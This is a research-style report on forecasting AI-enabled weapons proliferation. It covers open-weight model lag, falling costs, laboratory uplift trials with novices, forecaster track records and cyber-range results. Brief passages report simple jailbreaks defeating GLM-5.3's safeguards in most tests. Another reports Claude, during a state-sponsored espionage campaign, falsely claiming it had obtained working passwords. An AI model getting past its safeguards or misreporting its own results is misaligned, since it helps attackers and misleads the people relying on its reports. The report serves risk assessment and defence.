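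The lag depends on when it is measured as well as on the models. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 because no better open model was released in the next 29 days. Three earlier open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the time between a capability first existing and its wide release could be longer than any of these figures.

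Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

For weapons, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag across all abilities, and analysts have measured it best in cyber. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is about 6–7 months behind the best closed models. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell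 and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the leading open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were 4–7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a shorter lag for narrow tasks than for attacks on simulated networks, and warns against applying the cyber result to other fields. No comparable series exists for biology or chemistry, so assuming a six-month lag in those fields would be a guess.

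Extrapolating from short trends in the lag between open and closed models is also unreliable. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months on METR's tasks, but that their time horizon doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then keep pulling further ahead. That is unlikely, because developers who are behind can copy what has already worked, and they lose that advantage as they catch up.

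Individuals can't necessarily run every model they can download, because the largest need server hardware, which they must buy or rent. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

Access also widens as prices fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of achieving a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

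The price of an AI capability falls fastest when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. This may be because the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until rivals match it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline because it measures posted prices across the market, adjusted for model quality. These fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models process so much more text for each task. The estimated price trend also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training changes the trend by 0.49 log points a year, even though it barely affects how the models rank.

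Someone looking for dangerous help needs only the cheapest model that is good enough, so Roodman and Bye's question is closer to the one that matters here. Zhu's objection is still serious, because a weapons project is a long task, not a series of exam questions. AISI has some evidence on the cost of completed cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost about $6. This is evidence that the cost of finished work has fallen, at least in cyber, though AISI used advertised prices and compared only a few models.

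### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and methods, which reduce the cost of training a model to a given level. More people can afford to reach that level (the access effect), while those who could already afford it can use the savings to train a better model (the performance effect). Capabilities spread, but the biggest spenders may still reach each new one first, so lower costs do not necessarily help newcomers catch up.

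Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of a given level of performance halves every year, and a leader spends 1,000 times as much on training as a follower. It takes about ten halvings to reduce a cost by a factor of 1,000, so the follower reaches the leader's present level in about ten years. If neither changes its budget, the follower stays about ten years behind. In general, the lag is *h* × log₂*R*, where *h* is the time for the cost to halve and *R* is the ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's.

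Publishing a model's weights bypasses this process. The developer has already paid for training, so everyone else pays only to run the model. This is one reason observed lags are months, even though a small group could never afford to train a frontier model itself.

The leaders' advantage is more reassuring for some weapons than for others. In cyber operations, a defender with a better model may find and fix a weakness before an attacker with an older one can use it. With biological weapons, a model that is good enough to help an attacker stays good enough after better models are released. The leader's newer model helps only if someone uses it to improve defences such as detection or treatment.

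The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that falling prices will lead to "proliferation by default", with weapons becoming easier to get unless governments intervene. Its argument is strongest for cyber weapons, which depend mainly on expertise that AI can supply, and weakest for nuclear weapons, which also depend on materials and heavy industry. The essay places biological and chemical weapons closer to cyber weapons, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but failed to make effective biological weapons because its members did not understand them well enough.

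That case shows that money can't always replace expertise, but it doesn't show that an AI model could have supplied the missing expertise, because some of what the cult lacked may have been tacit knowledge. The essay treats a working laboratory as inexpensive and gives less attention to whether untrained people could use one. Its distinction between expertise and materials is still useful because it indicates where cheaper AI would matter most if the AI's advice worked.

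### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long, but usually get some warning before it becomes common. The warning comes when a frontier model first shows that a dangerous capability is possible, and defenders can use the time before it spreads to prepare. Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer.

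In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected users. Those users found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch's independent cyber index also puts the two models close together.

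After defenders find a weakness, users remain exposed until they install the repair, and the published repair gives attackers information in the meantime. Epoch researchers tested this with the browser Firefox. By studying published security fixes that had not yet reached users, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each. The same method failed against Chrome. Defenders can therefore lose part of the buffer while repairs are on their way to users.

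By June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were urging organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer reserve powerful cyber capabilities for well-meaning users.

A buffer of a few months is much less useful for biological threats. A software company can ship an update in days, whereas vaccine factories, disease surveillance and laws on DNA synthesis take years. Governments would have to start before a frontier model showed the capability, based on a forecast of when it would.

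### How the inputs affect a ten-year forecast

A simple model connects the trends:

date of wide access = frontier date + lag

The frontier date is when the best closed model first reaches a dangerous capability. Suppose no model has the capability yet and the forecast covers January 2027 to December 2036. The table shows how long the capability would be widely available within that decade.

| Frontier date | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 10 months | Lag of 24 months |
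|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 8 years 9 months | 8 years 2 months | 7 years |
| January 2032 | 4 years 9 months | 4 years 2 months | 3 years |
| January 2036 | 9 months | 2 months | None |

Most published estimates of the lag fall between 3 and 10 months. Going from the low end of that range to the high end changes the exposure by seven months, whereas moving the frontier date from 2028 to 2036 changes it by eight years.

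Exposure can be converted into risk by assuming that an attack has a hazard rate of 1% a year before wide access and 3% a year after it. With a frontier date of January 2028, the ten-year risk is 24.4% for a three-month lag and 23.4% for a ten-month lag. With a frontier date of January 2036 and a three-month lag, it is 10.9%. The lag matters a great deal to a security team with software to repair, but a ten-year forecaster should spend far more effort on estimating the frontier date and whether wide access would triple the hazard rate.

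Cost works differently:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here C₀ is the starting cost, *t* is the time elapsed and *h* is the halving time. Roodman and Bye's average 13-fold fall implies a halving time of about 3.2 months, and their slower 4.7-fold fall implies 5.4 months. Zhu's quality-adjusted index implies about 11.4 months.

If a project's AI work costs $1 million at first, the cost falls to $1,000 after about 2.7 years at the fastest of these rates, 4.5 years at the middle one and 9.5 years at the slowest. If the price per completed task has really stopped falling, the cost never reaches $1,000. The halving time can therefore matter as much as the frontier date when the starting cost is high. If the starting cost is only $10,000, even the slowest rate brings it to $1,000 in just over three years.

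In this formula, only the price of AI falls. If the project also needs $200,000 of equipment and materials, its total cost can't fall below $200,000, however fast AI gets cheaper.

### What could lengthen the lag

Chips are the most obvious constraint on the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Chinese developers are also more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply, and that trade data suggest about $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. Yet the cyber lag that AISI measured shrank under these conditions. Past shortages did not keep Chinese models far behind, though tighter controls might still work.

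China might itself restrict releases. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. In that form the controls would probably have little effect on the lag, but they would give officials a licensing system they could tighten later.

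American restrictions have so far affected closed models more than open ones. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 soon afterwards (Lambert, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*). According to Mozilla, Washington also debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban would bind American developers, but it could not remove copies that people already have or stop releases in other countries.

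Laboratories might choose to stop publishing weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason. Money may matter more than safety concerns in the long run. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training on feedback from their users.

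A long lag requires every capable laboratory to refrain from releasing, since a single release ends it. Amazon's publication of Ergo in December 2026 suggests that companies still see reasons to release. Even a long lag would have a limited effect on a ten-year forecast. In the example with a frontier date of January 2028, lengthening the lag from three months to two years reduces the risk only from 24.4% to 21.6%, unless defenders use the extra time to lower the hazard rate.

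### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about frontier AI and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, but models reached 94% by September.

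These errors are correlated, because a single surprise, such as faster progress in reasoning, would make many forecasts too low at once. Todd's results are therefore closer to one large miss than to dozens of separate ones. Results over eighteen months are also weak evidence about the accuracy of ten-year forecasts. Still, these forecasts were too low, while the experts in Lugar's survey expected too many new nuclear states. A forecaster who combines AI progress with weapons proliferation has to allow for both errors and can't assume that they cancel out.

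Forecasts of the lag have a shorter track record. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Later measurements put the best Chinese model six months behind or slightly less. An error of a few months would hardly affect a ten-year forecast.

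Informed people's forecasts for frontier AI still differ by more than a decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term to mean, roughly, an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel had expected this to take longer, but changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

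The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

The forecasts disagree partly because they use different milestones. A machine with typical human abilities should arrive before one that can do every job. None of the three forecast when AI could help someone make a weapon, which might happen well before any of these milestones. But their dates show how widely the model's inputs can vary. Patel's date would leave more than six years of wide access before the end of 2036 if a particular capability needed AI as good as the best experts, while Erdil's median would leave none if it needed full automation.

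### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmark scores measure what AI models can do, so even a perfect forecast of them would not predict how far dangerous weapons will spread. That also depends on whether people want such weapons, use a model's advice correctly and get past every other barrier. Models could improve for ten years without lowering the hardest barrier. A small improvement could also remove the one barrier that mattered, and the risk would then jump with little change in the trend line.

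Cyber benchmarks come closest to measuring the danger itself, because a model can carry out much of an attack on a computer, as AISI's network tests show. Biological and chemical work also depends on manual laboratory work, so good benchmark scores in those fields may not lead to success in the laboratory. For nuclear weapons, general benchmarks are almost no help in judging whether a state can get fissile material without detection.

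## Controlled experiments: how much AI helps novices

Biology benchmarks suggest that AI could already help an amateur a great deal. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR notes in a post about the experiment that followed. But benchmarks test a model working alone on questions that experts wrote, while uplift also depends on how well a person uses the model and how well they would have done without it.

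Researchers can't compare how the same novice learns a task with and without AI, because a person can learn it for the first time only once. A randomised trial instead compares groups of people assigned at random, which spreads talent, experience and motivation roughly evenly between the groups. If only one group gets AI and the results differ by more than chance would explain, AI is the likely cause. Letting people choose their group would not work, because those who chose AI might also be keener or more skilled.

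### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a working laboratory. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

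Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff taught them safety but no techniques, told them only what to achieve, and left them to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The scientists who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The five tasks used low-risk materials to simulate parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three, because failing at any one would stop someone from making a virus.

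Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would still occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759), so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish the whole sequence.

AI looks slightly better on the individual tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates, which correspond to these numbers of people:

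| Task | With AI (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, which the AI group managed about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with five independent tasks and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if AI has no effect.

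Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. A statistical model of how far each person got is more informative, and it puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

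After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted another model that combines the results of all five tasks. In this model, AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that AI helps modestly, but it may not help at all, and a threefold gain on a typical task is unlikely.

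### What such a small trial could miss

The researchers had planned for many more successes. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31) would complete the core tasks. Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did, and Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the researchers' test to find a significant difference.

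Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success and 73% for a tripling. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from a success rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds gives 12.3%, or nine or ten people out of 77, and tripling them gives 17.4%, or about 13 people.

A reader who had thought it equally likely that AI had no effect and that it doubled the odds should now favour "no effect" by about 60 to 40, because such a trial finds no significant difference at least 95% of the time in the first case and 64% of the time in the second. If the alternative was that AI tripled the odds, they should favour "no effect" by about 78 to 22. The AI group's slightly lower score strengthens both conclusions a little. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect its designers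 planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling, which would still matter if many people tried.

### Why the models didn't help more

The AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some tacit knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, may be easier to pick up from a demonstration than from text. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed much. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the group without it became more confident that it would have helped.

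Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task, 27 used the wrong materials in their final attempts and another four used the wrong method. These figures come from *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The trial's records had made poor manual skill seem the main problem, because they counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, yet only 12 finished. The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several combinations of materials and then used a wrong one.

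That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% in the original count. Choosing the materials takes no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions.

If all 60 people had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed bad advice may also have been better at lab work. Even if better advice had doubled the number who finished all three core tasks, from four to eight, the difference would not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size.

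How quickly people can learn the manual part is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that basic laboratory skills take weeks to learn and only expert judgement takes years. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. However, few people in either group managed the two harder core tasks.

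### Bigger gains on a computer

AI made a much larger difference when people worked only on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. "In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The models were from about the same generation as those in the Active Site trial.

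The novices with AI did better than the internet group on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology exercise in which everybody received the key scientific paper, so the internet group did not have to find it. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices gave roughly 3.4 times as many correct answers. The study's main result, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

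The models on their own often outperformed the novices who were using them. The novices failed to draw out the best answers, or got them and didn't use them. They were also overconfident in their work. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average.

This study has weaknesses too. The ten people without a science background worked on several of the sets, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed rotation, while the other 47 typically did one coding task each. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few people answering many questions. But the gap is large and appears on nearly every set, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

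### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study, also in a real laboratory but with only ten participants. The researchers recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never done laboratory work and asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

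Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time. Everyone who failed could try again, and four of the five with AI had succeeded by the end. The total for the group without AI is unclear. The paper gives it as three of five, but the successes it reports, one at the first attempt and one at the second, add up to two.

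People who got stuck received help from an expert, so the pilot did not test what a novice could do alone. It was more useful for showing how AI advice fails. An earlier version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

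Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies of uplift should focus on describing how AI helps or fails, because people and laboratories vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense. The Active Site transcripts show how valuable such description can be. But a forecaster also needs to know the size of the effect, which description alone can't provide. The larger trial included both description and measurement, and its main weakness was having too few successes to compare.

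### How all three results can be right

Answering questions is only part of a laboratory project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a 40% chance of making a workable plan and a 15% chance of carrying it out, which gives a 6% overall chance of success. If AI raises the first figure to 60% and doesn't change the second, the overall chance rises to 9%. AI has clearly helped with planning, but in two groups of 76 people, the expected result is about five successes without AI and seven with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

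The large gain on the computer tasks also started from a very low level. Even with AI, the novices got more than four out of five of those hard questions wrong. A person who needs several correct answers in a row could be much more likely to succeed with AI and still fail nearly every time.

The Los Alamos procedure was shorter and easier, and an expert was available to help participants who got stuck. Help from AI is more likely to lead to a finished result when there are no other obstacles. The pilot's result is compatible with a large effect, a small effect or no effect, so it does not contradict either of the other studies.

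### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site trial was published, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its main result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their predictions with the actual result.

| Group | People | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
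| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virology experts | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall median forecasts amount to about nine successes without AI and 21 with it. Superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off. The virologists erred mainly by overestimating how many beginners would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual rate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their routine tasks were to learn.

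The ranking of the three groups is fairly robust. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the responses, superforecasters had the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and this was a single trial. In Todd's review of AI forecasts, superforecasters underestimated progress by more than the experts did. A habit of expecting little change would make their forecasts less accurate when AI improves rapidly on benchmarks and more accurate when a trial finds no effect, so their success here does not show that they understand laboratory work better.

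The institute also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

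If the yearly risk stayed at its 2028 level, that revision would reduce the ten-year risk from 3.0% to 2.0%. A small revision seems right because the trial had limited statistical power and tested only one of the ways such an outbreak could begin. Skilled people can cause one deliberately, and laboratories can cause one by accident, without any novice involved.

Respondents then gave conditional forecasts, a method the institute had also used in its 2025 study of epidemic risk. When they imagined that a repeat of the trial with newer models had found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast for the outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if other barriers still hold and some of the risk comes from accidents. Nobody has tested that relationship, and no experiment on novices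 could test it directly.

Most respondents expected AI to help more in future, but slowly. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030, with the middle half of the 2030 forecasts between 8% and 15%. Many of the same people had just overestimated the result of the first trial, which may have made them too cautious about the next. Models from 2026 correct some of the old mistakes, which is a reason to expect a 2026 result above 7%.

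A repeat of the same size could not test the 2030 forecast well. A rate of 11% is between eight and nine people out of 77, and the difference from the internet group's 6.6% would usually not be statistically significant. To have a 90% chance of detecting that gap (the original trial also aimed for 90%), a new trial would need about 700 people in each group.

### What one generation of models can show

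No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the best randomised evidence about hands-on work still comes from mid-2025 models, which developers have since replaced several times. METR counts four new frontier models released during Active Site's trial. Active Site gave participants some of the new releases as they came out, but GPT-5 became available only in the later weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days.

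Publication took another six months. Given how far open-weight models usually lag behind frontier models, they may by then have been about as capable as the models the novices had used. The transcript analysis came nine months after publication.

The trial may also have been harder or easier than a real attempt. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks. A determined person could take longer, learn to ask better questions and get help from friends. However, the organisers supplied a laboratory and all the materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, and participants did not have to hide from the police. Producing a harmless virus is also generally easier than producing influenza. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory.

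A different objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. The essay *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for the most extreme risks and will come first. Experts already have the hands-on skill, so good advice may remove the last barrier, and they can spot errors that mislead beginners. But a forecast about proliferation also depends on how many people could eventually make a weapon, and there are far more novices than experts. Studies of experts would be more useful for forecasting the next few years, while studies of novices would help more in forecasting how widely the ability could spread within ten. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

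The 2025 trial is best treated as a starting point for a ten-year forecast. It measured how often beginners succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about widely, and its results make a very large effect from 2025 models unlikely. Because it measured that effect at only one point in time, it can't show whether the effect will grow or how quickly.

### Turning trials into a trend

METR proposes running a trial about every six months, or a continuous one in which new participants join as new models come out. The first trial cost $1.9 million. At that price, two trials a year for ten years would cost $38 million, though adding another model to a trial already running should be fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed. METR thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since four people worked on the first trial full-time for over a year.

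A series of trials could reveal a trend that no single trial would show. If the AI group did slightly better each time, the combined results might be convincing even though each result alone could be luck. The organisers would have to keep the tasks, time limit and type of participant the same, and include a new internet-only group each time because search engines and video sites will change too. A third group using an old model would help separate the effect of better models from the effect of people getting better at using them.

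Some tasks would eventually become too easy to be useful. If nearly everyone in both groups could grow cells, that task would no longer measure any improvement, and neither would a harder one that nobody could finish. Researchers can address this by including tasks of varying difficulty and running old and new ones side by side for a while, so that results remain comparable over time when a task is dropped. Recording each step would also let them see which barrier was weakening well before the number of complete successes changed.

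Governments and developers could decide in advance which results would trigger a response. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find. Starting from 6.6%, that would mean about 17 successes out of 77, and a trial the size of the first would probably detect it. METR wants developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are urgently needed, because building them takes months. It also warns that testing after release makes sense only if the release can be reversed, and an open-weight release can't be.

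Over ten years, AI may also take over some of the manual work that these trials measure. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a laboratory robot and its instruments, although people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. Such equipment might greatly reduce the hands-on skill someone needs, but they would still have to buy it or persuade its owner to run the work. Trials that tested only beginners working by hand would not detect this change, so later trials would also need a group with access to automated equipment.

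## Observed misuse and developers' own risk judgements

Real-world misuse is more direct evidence than experiments of what criminals and governments will do with AI models, because volunteers in a trial mean no harm. Most of this evidence comes from cyber attacks, because attackers need little beyond software and many people already break into computers for money or for a state. Forecasters can therefore begin to compare what they expected from AI in cyber with what happened.

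### From a weak test network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far a model can carry an attack by itself on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

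OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The improvement from three successes to six could be luck, since if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved a second range that no model had solved before.

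AISI could not say in April whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, because the small range had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models in its title solved the range in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

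*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

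*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways the test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion. It was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results are good evidence that these models can break into a fairly secure network that nobody is watching, but how they would do against an alert security team is still unknown.

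### What attackers did

AI-assisted attacks on real organisations began before any of these tests. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) notes that in autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large cyber-espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about thirty organisations and got into a few. Claude, the Anthropic model used in the campaign, made mistakes such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

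On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated tools originally built for security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. AI made the attackers faster and more persistent and reduced their costs, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, though future tools may be stealthier.

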